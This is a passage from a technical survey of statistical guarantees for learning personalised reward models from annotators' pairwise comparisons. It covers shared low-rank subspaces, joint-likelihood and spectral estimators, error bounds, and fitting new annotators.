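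The improvement comes from the low rank of the error matrix. The true parameter vectors form the columns of a d × M matrix Θ⋆, and the estimates form the columns of Θ̂. Both matrices have rank r, so their difference has rank at most 2r, and all the annotators' error vectors lie in a common space of at most 2r dimensions. If that space were fixed in advance, only the noise within it would matter. That noise has about 2r dimensions per annotator instead of d, so the total would fall to order Mr/n.

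But the space depends on the estimates and therefore on the noise. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by proving the bound for a finite grid of spaces that comes close to every possible one. With a lemma of Du and colleagues, the logarithm of the number of grid points is of order rd log d, and a bound that holds at all of them at once has to pay for that logarithm. The result is

∑ₘ ‖θ̂ₘ − θₘ⋆‖²_Σₘ ≲ ( Mr + rd log d + log(1/δ) ) / n.

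Dividing by M gives an average squared error per annotator of order (r + rd log d / M)/n. This matches the parameter count apart from the factor log d, and is smaller than the theorem's bound by a factor of about r. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the average squared error is about 15 times smaller than for separate fits at M = 1,000, and about 380 times smaller at M = 100,000. The argument so far does not use diversity.

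However, the average error can be small even when the estimate for one annotator is very bad. If the total squared error over 1,000 annotators is 10, each may have a squared error of 0.01, or one may have a squared error of 10 and the rest zero. The remaining two steps rule out the second case.

The next step uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how far the leading directions of a matrix can turn when its entries change a little. The turn is small if the change is small compared with the strength of the weakest leading direction. Under the diversity condition, the weakest of the r directions in Θ⋆ has a squared strength of order M/r. Since the smallest eigenvalue of Σ⋆ is at least a constant, the previous bound also limits the ordinary squared distance between Θ̂ and Θ⋆. Dividing that distance by M/r gives, for a suitable rotation of Û,

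‖Û − U‖² ≲ (r/M) · ( Mr + rd log d + log(1/δ) ) / n = ( r² + d r² log d / M + (r/M) log(1/δ) ) / n.

The extra factor of r enters here because the proof treats the term Mr, which was noise in the individual heads, as if all of it had tilted the subspace. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out a term of the same form, r²/n, in a regression bound by Du and colleagues. Tripuraneni and colleagues' own estimator for numerical responses avoids this term, which suggests that it comes from the method of proof and not from the difficulty of the problem.

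Finally, the proof fixes Û, which splits the joint likelihood into M separate logistic regressions, each with r slightly inaccurate features. The error in annotator m's head is at most of order √((r + log(M/δ))/n) plus the subspace error. Adding the head and subspace errors gives the theorem. No annotator can have a very bad estimate, because each head is fitted to that annotator's own n comparisons within the same accurate subspace.

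### Why the theorem does not cover scarce data

Requiring n to be much larger than d rules out most of the cases where one would want a shared subspace. With 4,096 features, for example, ten times d is 40,960 comparisons from each annotator, or about 680 hours of work at one comparison a minute.

Zhong and colleagues need the condition because their proof relies on every annotator's covariance matrix Σₘ being within 10% of Σ⋆ in every direction. This is impossible with fewer than d comparisons, since Σₘ is then zero in some directions while Σ⋆ is not. When annotators supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of them. So if even one annotator supplies only five comparisons, the theorem gives no guarantee for any annotator, although an analyst could leave that person out of the fit.

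An annotator who meets the condition already has enough comparisons to be fitted alone. At n = 40,960, the separate fit has an error of about √(d/n) = 0.32, again with constants set to 1. The joint bound is 0.23 with 1,000 annotators and 0.05 with 100,000. So the theorem shows that sharing makes an adequate estimate more precise, but not that it makes estimation possible for someone with 50 comparisons. The first version of the paper remarked that about r² comparisons per annotator could suffice to learn individual rewards. The rate has that form, but for r = 8 it would mean 64 comparisons, which is too few to meet the theorem's condition.

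Treating groups as annotators could help meet the condition, since a country or a profession can supply tens of thousands of comparisons, but it leaves few annotators, and the bound improves on separate fits only with more than about 530. Even if n only had to equal d, meeting both requirements would take at least 2.2 million comparisons. Both are much easier to meet with fewer features. With d = 100 and r = 3, the break-even point is about 41 annotators, and each needs several hundred comparisons.

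Results for numerical responses indicate that learning the subspace does not inherently require the condition. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that a constant number of responses per task can be enough to learn the subspace if the number of tasks is of order dr (about 33,000 in the running example), up to logarithmic factors. They add that the parameters of any single task cannot be recovered in this setting. An annotator who gives two answers can therefore help locate the subspace even if their own head remains almost unknown.

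### General representations and personal policies

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, independently studied the same problem. They replace the linear map Uᵀ with a function ψ from a chosen class, such as neural networks. ψ maps the d features to r features, and annotator m's reward is the inner product of these r features with that annotator's head. They also allow functions other than the logistic to link reward gaps to choice probabilities. As before, the estimator maximises the likelihood jointly over the representation and all heads.

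Their procedure ends with a separate policy for each annotator, which it selects by pessimism, with each policy's value measured relative to a reference policy. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds how much annotator m loses relative to any target policy, such as the one that is best for that annotator. For Bradley–Terry choices, and leaving out a regularisation term that can be made as small as one likes, the loss is at most a constant times

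Λₘ √( r log(𝒩/δ) / (γ⁴N) + (r + log(M/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

The coverage coefficient Λₘ is the largest possible ratio of a reward's error on the target policy to its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The first error is in the reward gap between the target and reference policies, and the second is in the reward gaps within the pairs. The number 𝒩 measures the model's complexity. It is roughly the size of the smallest list of reward functions such that every permitted combination of representation and heads is within 1/N of an entry.

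For linear representations, Park and colleagues show that log 𝒩 is at most of order dr + Mr, again the parameter count, up to a logarithmic factor. Substituting this into the first term gives r(dr + Mr)/N, which equals (dr²/M + r²)/n. The two papers therefore obtain the same rate with different arguments, up to logarithmic factors. For neural networks, one can substitute known bounds on 𝒩 instead.

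The formula also shows explicitly the curvature factor that Zhong and colleagues leave in the constant. If reward gaps reach 4, then 1/γ² is about 3,200 and 1/γ⁴ is about 10 million. The fourth power arises, both here and in Zhong and colleagues' proof, because the procedure divides by γ once when it fits the representation and again when it fits the heads.

Park and colleagues make three assumptions beyond the model. The first is the diversity condition, as stated above. The second, uniqueness, is that if two representations produce nearly the same rewards on average for a diverse set of heads, then they agree closely on every response after a suitable rotation. They prove this for linear representations when the features vary in all directions. For neural networks it remains a demanding assumption, because two networks can agree on nearly all the prompts in a dataset and still differ on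 unusual ones.

The third assumption, uniform concentration, is that beyond some sample size the covariances computed from the data are within 10% of their true values for all representations in the class. The proof requires each annotator to supply that many comparisons. For linear representations, this number is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The result therefore depends, through this assumption, on the same condition that limits the theorem of Zhong and colleagues.

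Even without these three assumptions, Park and colleagues can bound the sum of all annotators' losses. In the linear case, this bound implies an average loss of order √((dr/M + r)/n) if coverage is good for every annotator. The first step of the other proof likewise gave an average error that was smaller than the individual bound and did not depend on diversity.

Without diversity, the guarantee for a particular annotator is much weaker. It is of order √((dr + Mr)/n), which grows with the number of annotators and is always worse than the bound for a separate fit, because the proof can no longer rule out that the whole error falls on one person. Diversity therefore turns a guarantee about the population into a guarantee about each of its members. This matters a great deal for a system that is meant to personalise, since the error is likely to fall on an annotator with unusual values.

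### Lower bounds and the remaining gap

Both papers prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(r/n) on every problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ. Park and colleagues measure the loss of a personal policy, while Zhong and colleagues measure the loss in a welfare criterion. Both proofs adapt Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for one annotator, replacing d with r.

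Zhong and colleagues' version has r/3 prompts with three responses each. For every prompt, the first response has a known reward, and the second is either better or worse than it by a small amount Δ, of order Λ√(r/n). Most comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses. Only about 2/Δ² involve the second, too few to tell reliably whether it is better than the first. For any policy, there are therefore cases where it chooses wrongly on a constant fraction of the prompts, losing Δ in reward each time.

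With very many annotators, and ignoring the logarithmic term, the upper bounds are of order Λr/√n, which is larger than the lower bounds by a factor of √r. For r = 8, this factor is 2.8, which corresponds to needing eight times as many comparisons for the same error bound. Both papers leave this gap open and relate it to the same gap in the work of Tripuraneni and colleagues, so sharper rates for the subspace might help to close it. Park and colleagues suggest that the gap disappears for general representations when log 𝒩 is small, but the M heads alone contribute about Mr to log 𝒩, which is enough to produce the r²/n term for any representation.

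The gap is wider for realistic numbers of annotators. At M = 1,000, the quantity in brackets in the upper bound is 2,254, about 280 times the r = 8 that takes its place in the lower bound, so the two bounds on the loss differ by a factor of 17. Most of this gap comes from the error in learning the subspace, which the lower bounds leave out because their construction allows the learner to know the subspace from the start.

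Zhong and colleagues' lower bound also covers a different situation from their upper bound. In the lower bound, all M annotators have the same reward and make identical choices on the same n comparisons, so additional annotators contribute no information. The upper bound assumes that annotators choose independently, and identical heads violate the diversity condition whenever r is at least 2. The lower bound is easier to interpret for a personal policy, because even when the subspace is known perfectly, an annotator's r coefficients have to be estimated from their own n comparisons, and the choices of people with other heads cannot replace those comparisons.

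## How accurately the shared subspace can be learned

Zhong and colleagues' bound on the squared subspace error includes a term r²/n that does not shrink as more annotators join. Other work removes this term by estimating the subspace separately, before any annotator's head. The error then falls to zero as annotators join, even if each supplies only two comparisons. But when the data are choices rather than numerical responses, the proofs assume Gaussian feature differences, which real embeddings may not satisfy.

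### Measuring the error in a subspace

An entry-by-entry comparison of Û with U would be meaningless, because the data determine U only up to a rotation. The sine-theta distance compares projections instead. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the true subspace, and let P̂ do the same for the estimated subspace. The distance is

sin Θ = ‖P̂ − P‖,

where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. If r = 1, this is the sine of the angle between two lines. In general, it is the largest distance from a unit vector in the true subspace to the nearest point of the estimated one. At a distance of 0.1, the estimated subspace captures at least 99% of the squared length of every annotator's parameter vector.

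The distance depends only on the worst-estimated direction. If an estimate matches seven of eight directions exactly but misses the eighth entirely, the distance is 1, the largest possible value.

How hard a direction is to find depends on how strongly the annotators' rewards vary along it. The covariance of the annotators' parameters (without subtracting their mean) is

Σ_θ = (1/M) ∑ₘ θₘθₘᵀ.

This matrix has r nonzero eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λᵣ, the same as those of the matrix of heads in the diversity condition. The smallest, λᵣ, is the annotators' average squared component along the least represented direction. It is at most 1/r if every parameter vector has length at most 1. The subspace is well represented if λ₁ and λᵣ are both of order 1/r.

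### Two comparisons per annotator

Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated the subspace by weighting each matrix xxᵀ by the squared response y², summing over all N observations, and taking the r leading eigenvectors. Responses tend to be large in magnitude when x has a large component in the shared subspace, so the weighting emphasizes directions in that subspace. For numerical responses and Gaussian features, their error bound is of order √(d/(Nλᵣ²)), which is √(dr²/N) in the well-represented case. Their lower bound in that case is √(dr/N). Du and colleagues obtained the same upper bound for the joint fit, but only with n much larger than d. The upper and lower bounds therefore differed by a factor of √r.

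This estimator fails for choices. If choices are coded as +1 or −1, every squared response is 1, and the sum reflects only which pairs the annotators saw. No method can always learn the subspace from one comparison per annotator. Suppose half the annotators want the opposite of what the other half wants. If each annotator makes only one comparison, knowing who made each choice adds nothing to the pooled choices, which split 50–50 on every pair. Two comparisons from the same annotator contain information about the subspace, because someone who has chosen the more formal response is likely to choose the more formal one again.

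Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, build their estimator from products of this kind. They split each annotator's observations into two halves and average yx within each half, which gives two vectors z̄ₘ and z̃ₘ. They then form

Z = ∑ₘ nₘ z̄ₘz̃ₘᵀ,

where nₘ is annotator m's number of observations, and take the r leading singular vectors of Z. The two halves have independent noise, so the noise in their product averages to zero. If one multiplied a single average by itself, its squared noise would remain and could tilt the estimated subspace. Averaging before multiplying also reduces the noise, which then comes from M products instead of N.

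In the well-represented case, with at least two observations per annotator, the error is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√(dr/N) + √(Mdr²/N²).

We call the first part the counting term because it compares the number of entries in U, roughly dr, with the number of observations, N. We call the second the pairing term, for a reason explained below. Niu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for numerical responses with Gaussian features and noise. Their upper bound also covers logistic choices if the feature differences are standard Gaussian.

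Learning the subspace takes on the order of dr or r√(Md) observations, whichever is larger, while separate fits need about Md in total. Sharing therefore needs fewer observations whenever M exceeds r. The joint-likelihood theorem implied a threshold of about 530 annotators, but that was mostly an artefact of its proof, as expected from the parameter count.

Annotators who supply little data no longer weaken the guarantee for everyone. If the heads are drawn at random with equal variance in every direction, the subspace stays well represented as long as no annotator supplies more than C√(M/r) times the average number of comparisons, where C is a constant. With M = 1,000 annotators and r = 8, this limit is about 11 times the average if C = 1.

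In simulations with numerical responses, 120 features and 1,000 annotators, Niu and colleagues' estimator had lower error than Tripuraneni and colleagues' estimator. The advantage grew when annotators had between 2 and 118 observations each and saw differently distributed features. Splitting each annotator's data into six groups instead of two, and multiplying averages across all pairs of groups, reduced the error further.

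### The cost of spreading a budget thinly

Suppose a developer can pay for about 3.28 million comparisons and must decide how many annotators to recruit. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the counting term is 0.1 however the developer divides the comparisons among annotators. The pairing term is √(r/n) times as large, so it is the larger of the two when n, the number of comparisons per annotator, is less than r. The table sets all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithmic factors.

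| Comparisons per annotator (n) | Annotators (M) | Counting term | Pairing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 65,536 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 409,600 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1,638,400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With two comparisons per annotator, the developer would need about 4.6 times the budget to match the error from 50 per annotator. For a much smaller project, the bound gives no guarantee with either number of comparisons. With 1,000 annotators and 50 comparisons each, for example, the bound's two terms are 0.81 and 0.32, and their sum exceeds the largest possible distance.

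The penalty arises because information about the subspace comes partly from pairs of comparisons by the same person. Since N = Mn, the pairing term equals √(dr²/(Mn²)), and Mn² is about twice the number of such pairs. Halving n and doubling M keeps the number of comparisons the same but halves the number of same-person pairs.

Niu and colleagues conclude that a manager with a fixed budget should favour participants who supply a lot of data. This advice has a limit for preference data, because going from 50 to 800 comparisons per person lowers the total only from 0.14 to 0.11 while cutting the number of people by a factor of 16. A smaller sample may also miss a rare value. If 1% of people hold it, a sample of 100 annotators has a 37% chance of including none of them.

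### Averaging chosen minus rejected features

When some directions are much less represented than others, Niu and colleagues' upper bound exceeds their lower bound by a factor of up to √(λ₁/λᵣ). *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) removes this factor. One of its settings is binary classification, in which y is 1 with probability g(⟨θₘ,x⟩) and 0 otherwise, x is standard Gaussian, and each parameter vector θₘ has length at most 1. If g is the logistic function and x is a feature difference, this is the linear Bradley–Terry model. Showing the two responses in random order gives the feature differences the zero mean this setting requires, but does not make them Gaussian.

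Their first-moment estimator summarises each annotator by a single vector,

ẑₘ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ yₘᵢxₘᵢ,

and takes the r leading singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are these M summaries. If one codes the choices as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the summary is simply the average features of the chosen responses minus those of the rejected ones. Nobody has to fit a reward for any individual or know the exact form of g.

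The estimator works because of Stein's identity, a property of the Gaussian distribution. For the logistic function it gives

E[yx] = E[σ′(⟨θ,x⟩)] θ.

This is because x is a standard Gaussian vector, so its parts along θ and perpendicular to θ are independent. The annotator's choice depends only on the part along θ, so the perpendicular part has mean zero whichever response is chosen and drops out of the average. The average therefore points along θ, and the expected summaries span the shared subspace.

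The multiplier is the average slope of the logistic curve, which is about 0.21 when θ has length 1, or 0.41 with the +1 and −1 coding. It replaces the minimum slope γ in the earlier bounds, a large improvement in high dimensions. With d = 4,096, standard Gaussian feature differences have a length of about 64, which makes γ close to zero. But most of that length is perpendicular to θ, so the typical reward gap is only about 1. As θ gets longer, the average slope falls in inverse proportion to its length, not exponentially.

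On average, the noise in the summaries also does not tilt the leading directions out of the subspace. Outside the subspace, the noise has the same variance in every direction and is uncorrelated with the noise inside, so it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue there. Only its random fluctuations cause error, and these shrink as M grows.

### The two-term rate

Cai and colleagues prove that for logistic choices with at least two comparisons per annotator, the error is at most of order

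√(d/(Nλᵣ)) + √(d/(Nnλᵣ²)).

In the well-represented case, λᵣ is of order 1/r and the formula reduces to the rate of Niu and colleagues. The formula does not depend on the largest eigenvalue, so a very common value does not make a rare one harder to learn. The counting term dominates when nλᵣ is above 1, and the pairing term dominates when it is below 1. The constants shift this threshold. For choices coded as +1 and −1 and parameter vectors of length 1, the squared multiplier is about 0.17, so the threshold should be nearer nλᵣ = 6.

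A simplified model explains both terms. Treat each annotator's summary as θₘ plus independent noise with variance 1/n in every coordinate. The average of the summaries multiplied by their own transposes is then Σ_θ plus three kinds of contribution:

- The products of signal and noise fluctuate by about √(λᵣd/N) in the weakest direction. Dividing by the strength λᵣ of that direction gives the counting term.
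- The products of noise with noise fluctuate by about √(d/(Nn)). Dividing by λᵣ gives the pairing term.
- The expected value of the noise products is the same in every direction and has no effect on the eigenvectors.

No method can avoid either term in general. For the pairing term, Cai and colleagues construct many candidate subspaces that share r − 1 directions and differ only in the last. Each annotator's coefficient along the last direction is positive or negative with equal probability, and the learner does not know the sign. The direction's main effect on single choices then cancels across annotators, so the learner can detect the direction only from combinations of choices by the same annotator. The information separating two candidates at distance sin Θ is of order Mn²λᵣ² sin²Θ, compared with Mnλᵣ sin²Θ when the signs are known. The number of candidates is exponential in d, so telling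 them apart takes information of order d. Setting each expression to order d and solving for sin Θ gives the two terms.

For choices, this lower bound requires n to be at least a constant times r and M to be at most exponential in n. It therefore does not show that the upper bound is optimal when each annotator makes only two comparisons, though the upper bound still holds in that case.

Their simulations agree with the theory. With numerical responses from 50,000 annotators, the error scaled as λᵣ to the power −0.54 above the transition and −0.91 below it, close to the predicted −½ and −1. With logistic choices, 20 features and 4,000 annotators, strengthening the common direction reduced the error at first but then hardly changed it, whereas raising λᵣ from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced it substantially.

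### One annotator with a distinct value

Suppose M − 1 annotators care only about how detailed a response is, and the remaining one cares only about how formal it is. If all parameter vectors have length 1, λ₁ = 1 − 1/M and λ₂ = 1/M. Cai and colleagues use this example for numerical responses, and the same formula holds for choices. The counting term becomes √(d/n) and the pairing term becomes √(dM)/n.

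The number of annotators cancels out of the counting term, leaving the error of a separate fit to the one person who values formality. The other annotators' comparisons do not help find that direction. More generally, if k of the M annotators hold the rare value, Nλᵣ equals kn, the number of comparisons from those k annotators, so recruiting more typical annotators does not increase it.

For d = 100 and n = 10,000, values more plausible for a group than for a person, the counting term is 0.1. With 1,000 annotators, the pairing term adds 0.03, while the earlier upper bound was about 3.2, too large to guarantee anything. With 100,000 annotators, the pairing term rises to 0.32 because noise in so many other summaries can resemble a rare direction.

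That increase is a worst case over all populations with the same λᵣ. This eigenvalue can be the same whether a minority holds the second value strongly or everyone holds it weakly, but a lone annotator who holds it strongly may be much easier to find. In this example, the noise in each summary has a squared length of about d/n = 0.01, while the distinct value contributes 1. An analyst who removed the common direction from every summary would see one annotator stand out and could then fit that annotator separately.

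With the sharper rate, a small minority also increases the error bound by less. In the earlier example with 10 dissenters among 1,000 annotators, the proof by Zhong and colleagues gave a bound on the squared subspace error about 5,000 times as large as with an even split. Once each annotator supplies well over 100 comparisons, the new bound is only about 50 times as large, because an even split would have 500 dissenters instead of 10.

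### When the feature differences are not Gaussian

Stein's identity requires a restriction on the distribution of feature differences that the Bradley–Terry model does not impose. Consider two independent features whose differences are always +1 or −1, and an annotator with θ = (2, 1). If choices y are coded as +1 and −1, the expected summary is (0.68, 0.22). It weights the first feature about three times as heavily as the second, although the annotator weights it only twice as heavily, and it points 8.6 degrees away from θ. If all annotators have this reward, the sine-theta distance converges to 0.15 instead of 0 as the amount of data grows. The bias arises because the logistic curve flattens when both features favour the same response. With numerical responses, the average of yx would point exactly along θ.

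The bias is smaller when a reward depends on many independent features, each with a small weight, because flattening then affects all of them about equally and the summary is nearly parallel to θ. The coordinates of real embeddings are generally not independent or Gaussian, and neither Niu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues test their estimators on embeddings of AI responses. The size of the bias in practice is therefore unknown.

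Correlated features cause a separate problem. If the feature differences are Gaussian with covariance matrix Γ, the average of yx points along Γθ instead of θ. When all annotators share the same Γ, one can estimate it from part of the data and transform the features so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix. Cai and colleagues show that this preserves the rate if the features vary by similar amounts in all directions. But when a programmer and a novelist rate answers to their own prompts, each has a different Γ. The vectors Γₘθₘ may then span a different subspace, possibly with more than r dimensions, even though the parameters θₘ lie in a shared r-dimensional subspace. Cai and colleagues leave this case open for choice data.

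A simulation with numerical responses shows how persistent such an error can be. Half the annotators had one feature covariance and half had another, and each annotator's parameters were estimated with a separate least-squares fit. Combining the fits directly left an error of about 0.20, even as the number of annotators rose to 204,800. Transforming the fits first so that their average noise was equal in every direction reduced the error to 0.005. This correction requires at least d observations per annotator, which removes much of the advantage of learning a shared subspace.

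### What happens to the √r gap

The term r²/n, which caused the gap of √r between the earlier upper and lower bounds, has no counterpart in the new rate.

Once the subspace is known accurately, the squared error in a head is of order r/n. In the well-represented case, an annotator's total squared error is then of order

r/n + dr/N + dr²/(nN).

Niu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for numerical responses from an annotator who joins after the subspace has been estimated. With many annotators, only the r/n term remains. This matches the lower bound, so the extra factor of r came from the earlier method of proof. When annotators give choices instead of numbers, the subspace part of the argument still holds when the feature differences are standard Gaussian. Neither paper extends the result to the loss of a policy, the quantity for which the √r gap was originally stated.

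With d = 4,096, r = 8, n = 50 and 1,000 annotators, the three terms sum to about 46/n, far below the roughly 2,240/n from the joint-likelihood theorem without its logarithmic term. That is still too large to be useful for someone with 50 comparisons, because the subspace remains uncertain. With 100,000 annotators, the sum is 8.4/n and the error is about 0.41 for a parameter vector of length 1. Sharing can therefore give a rough estimate where a separate fit gives none, which the earlier theorem could not show.

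Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, obtain part of this improvement without Gaussian features. They study the estimator that minimises the total loss over all parameter matrices of rank at most r, which for logistic loss is the joint maximum likelihood fit. Their assumptions are that the features have light tails and that each annotator's expected loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the average squared error over annotators is then of order

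(r/n + dr/N)/μ².

This matches the average error in the earlier proof, but it only requires n to exceed r, not d. Converting the average error into a bound on the subspace again multiplies the error by r, so the r²/n term returns. The gap therefore closes for the average annotator under fairly general designs, but it closes for every annotator only under the stricter designs that the spectral estimators require.

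### Computing the estimate

The spectral estimators avoid the non-convex joint likelihood by computing leading singular vectors, a standard calculation that cannot get stuck in local optima. The heads are then estimated by logistic regression, which is convex, so the whole procedure is fast. However, it still depends on the feature differences being Gaussian.

When n is at most r, fitting the subspace and heads jointly also has the weakness that a wrong subspace can fit the choices as well as the right one. An annotator's n feature differences are linearly independent when projected onto almost any r-dimensional subspace, so some head reproduces all of that annotator's choices. Only the cap on the length of the heads then distinguishes the right subspace from a wrong one. Even and Massoulié prove a related result for noiseless numerical responses with one observation per annotator. The rank-constrained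 fit can recover the subspace, but the required number of annotators grows exponentially with r. With too few annotators, some perfect fits have a subspace perpendicular to the true one.

Gradient descent on the subspace and heads together is closer to how developers train neural networks. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) proves that a two-phase version succeeds for squared loss, with numerical responses and Gaussian noise. The first phase starts from small random values and uses plain gradient descent to get close to the solution. The second phase adds a penalty that keeps the matrix of directions and the matrix of heads at the same scale. Without this penalty, one matrix could grow while the other shrank, leaving their product unchanged.

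If λ₁/λᵣ is bounded, the number of steps grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem. When there are fewer annotators than features, the average squared error is of order dr/N, up to logarithmic factors. This rate improves on earlier guarantees for likelihood-based methods by a factor of r and matches the known lower bound.

For Gaussian features, the proof requires about dr observations from every annotator, or roughly 33,000 in the running example. With that much data and noise variance 1, fitting each annotator separately would already give an average squared error of about 0.125. Fitting 1,000 annotators jointly lowers it to about 0.001. Ding and colleagues show that gradient descent can overcome the non-convexity, but their result does not cover the logistic loss or annotators with little data.

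Even and Massoulié give a polynomial-time method that covers the logistic loss. They replace the limit on the rank with a limit on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which makes the problem convex. When there are about as many annotators as features, the error bound becomes small once n, the number of comparisons per annotator, is well above √(rd). In the running example, √(rd) is about 180, compared with r = 8 for the rank-constrained fit and d = 4,096 for separate fits.

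## Learning a new annotator's reward from a few comparisons

An annotator who joins after training has no head yet. If their reward lies in the subspace that earlier annotators share, a developer can keep the estimated subspace fixed and learn only the newcomer's r coefficients. The accuracy of the learned reward depends on how many comparisons the newcomer supplies and how accurate the estimated subspace is.

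### Fitting a head on a frozen subspace

Suppose the newcomer supplies n₀ comparisons with feature differences xᵢ. The developer reduces each difference to the r numbers Ûᵀxᵢ and fits a head α̂₀ to them by logistic regression, with the same cap on the head's length as before. The estimated parameter vector is θ̂₀ = Ûα̂₀. In the running example, the fit has eight unknowns instead of 4,096.

Since θ̂₀ lies in the estimated subspace, Pythagoras' theorem splits the error in two, with P̂ again the projection onto that subspace:

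‖θ̂₀ − θ₀⋆‖² = ‖θ̂₀ − P̂θ₀⋆‖² + ‖(I − P̂)θ₀⋆‖².

The head part, ‖θ̂₀ − P̂θ₀⋆‖, comes mainly from the randomness of the newcomer's choices and is of order √(r/n₀). The subspace part, ‖(I − P̂)θ₀⋆‖, is the size of the component of the true reward that lies outside the frozen subspace. It is at most sin Θ times the length of θ₀⋆, and more comparisons from the newcomer do not reduce it.

The missing portion also distorts the fitted head. If feature differences are standard Gaussian, it acts like extra noise in the choices and shrinks the head slightly, by about 5% if the missing portion has length 0.5. The distortion is worse when features are correlated. If the subspace omits accuracy, and longer answers tend to be more accurate, some of the newcomer's taste for accuracy will appear in the fitted head as a taste for length.

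With 65,536 annotators and 50 comparisons from each, the subspace error in the earlier budget example was 0.14, with all constants set to 1. For a newcomer whose parameter vector has length 1, the head part of the error is 0.40 after 50 comparisons and 0.20 after 200. It falls to 0.14 after about 400, and after that most of the error comes from the subspace.

All this assumes that the newcomer's reward lies in the true shared subspace. If half the squared length of θ₀⋆ lies along a direction that no earlier annotator cared about, the error cannot fall below 0.71, however accurately the developer has learned the shared directions.

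### When sharing helps a newcomer

Niu and colleagues compare this procedure with a separate fit. They treat numerical responses, a well-represented subspace and a newcomer whose features have the identity matrix as their covariance. Up to logarithmic factors, the error with sharing is at most of order

√(dr/N) + √(Mdr²/N²) + √(r/n₀),

while a separate fit has an error of order √(d/n₀). Sharing therefore helps when n₀ is well below both N/r and N²/(Mr²). The feature dimension d drops out of this condition because the subspace error and the separate-fit error both grow like √d. If the training annotators each supplied at least r comparisons, N/r is the smaller of the two limits.

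In the example with 65,536 annotators, N/r is about 410,000. A person with 50 comparisons is far below that limit, and the error bound is 0.54 with sharing and 9.1 without. A company that contributes a million comparisons with one persistent reward is above the limit, and its bound is 0.14 with sharing, almost all from the subspace, and 0.06 without. The two bounds cross at about 190,000 comparisons. A newcomer with that much data could test both fits on held-out comparisons and keep the better one.

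The shared estimate can be poor even when the condition holds. With 1,000 training annotators and 50 comparisons from each, N/r is 6,250, so a newcomer with 50 comparisons should still share. But the error bound with sharing is 1.5, while predicting indifference between all responses would give an error of 1. These figures are a guide to the scaling, because Niu and colleagues prove only the subspace part of the bound when annotators give choices instead of numerical responses.

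Sharing a subspace also reduces the error that privacy adds. Differential privacy limits how much any one data point can affect the released estimate, usually by adding noise. Niu and colleagues show that the extra error for a newcomer is proportional to r/n₀ when the subspace is already known to the required accuracy, but proportional to d/n₀ for a private separate fit. In the running example, d/n₀ is 512 times r/n₀.

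### From the newcomer's head to a policy

Park and colleagues carry the same split through to the newcomer's policy. In their Theorem 3.2, the developer freezes the learned representation ψ, fits the newcomer's head and selects a policy by pessimism. For Bradley–Terry choices, and again leaving out the regularisation term, the newcomer's loss relative to a target policy is at most a constant times

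Λ₀ √( r log(𝒩/δ) / (γ⁴N) + (r + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n₀) ).

Here Λ₀ is the newcomer's coverage coefficient, and 𝒩 measures model complexity, as before. This bound differs from the one for training annotators in two places. The newcomer's n₀ replaces n in the head term, and log(1/δ) replaces log(M/δ) because the guarantee covers one person. The theorem still relies on diversity, uniqueness and uniform concentration among the training annotators.

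For linear representations, the representation term again contains r²/n, which recruiting more training annotators does not remove. Ignoring γ, the newcomer's sample size n₀ limits the guarantee only while it is below about n/r. If each training annotator supplied 40,960 comparisons, this threshold would be 5,120. But the representation term has two more powers of 1/γ, which lower the threshold to about two when reward gaps reach 4. Under the bound, nearly all of a newcomer's loss would then come from the representation, which probably reflects loose curvature factors more than any real difficulty.

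### More annotators or more comparisons from each

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) studies how the training data affects a newcomer. Its Reward Feature Model replaces the last layer of a reward network with r outputs, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of those outputs. Training adjusts the whole network together with the annotators' weights. Logistic regression on the frozen outputs then estimates a newcomer's weights.

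Their first bound takes a fixed model and compares its average loss on the training data, L_S, with its expected loss L on a comparison by a randomly drawn person. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L_S| ≤ (1/(3M)) [ g + √( g² + 18gM(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = log(2/δ).

V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance across people of each person's average loss. For large M, the bound is close to √(2g(V_within/n + V_between)/M). It goes to zero as M grows, even with one comparison per person. If only n grows, it levels off, because more data from the same people does not make them more representative.

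If M people make n comparisons each and the total N = Mn is fixed, the bound depends on (V_within + nV_between)/N, which is smallest at n = 1. For example, with V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and N = 50,000, the bound is about 0.003 if 50,000 people make one comparison each and 0.010 if 1,000 people make 50 each.

This is compatible with Niu and colleagues' finding that a budget spread too thinly gives a worse subspace, because the two results answer different questions. Barreto and colleagues' first bound concerns how accurately a fixed model's performance can be estimated, which improves with a wider sample of people. Niu and colleagues ask how well the data determine the model, and every additional annotator adds another unknown head. With one comparison per annotator, the data may contain no information about the subspace.

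Barreto and colleagues also bound the excess loss of the model that fits the training data best. This bound replaces g with log(2C/δ), where C is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class. If C stays the same as annotators are added, n = 1 remains the best choice. But if each annotator has a free head, log C can grow in proportion to M and cancel the gain from dividing by M.

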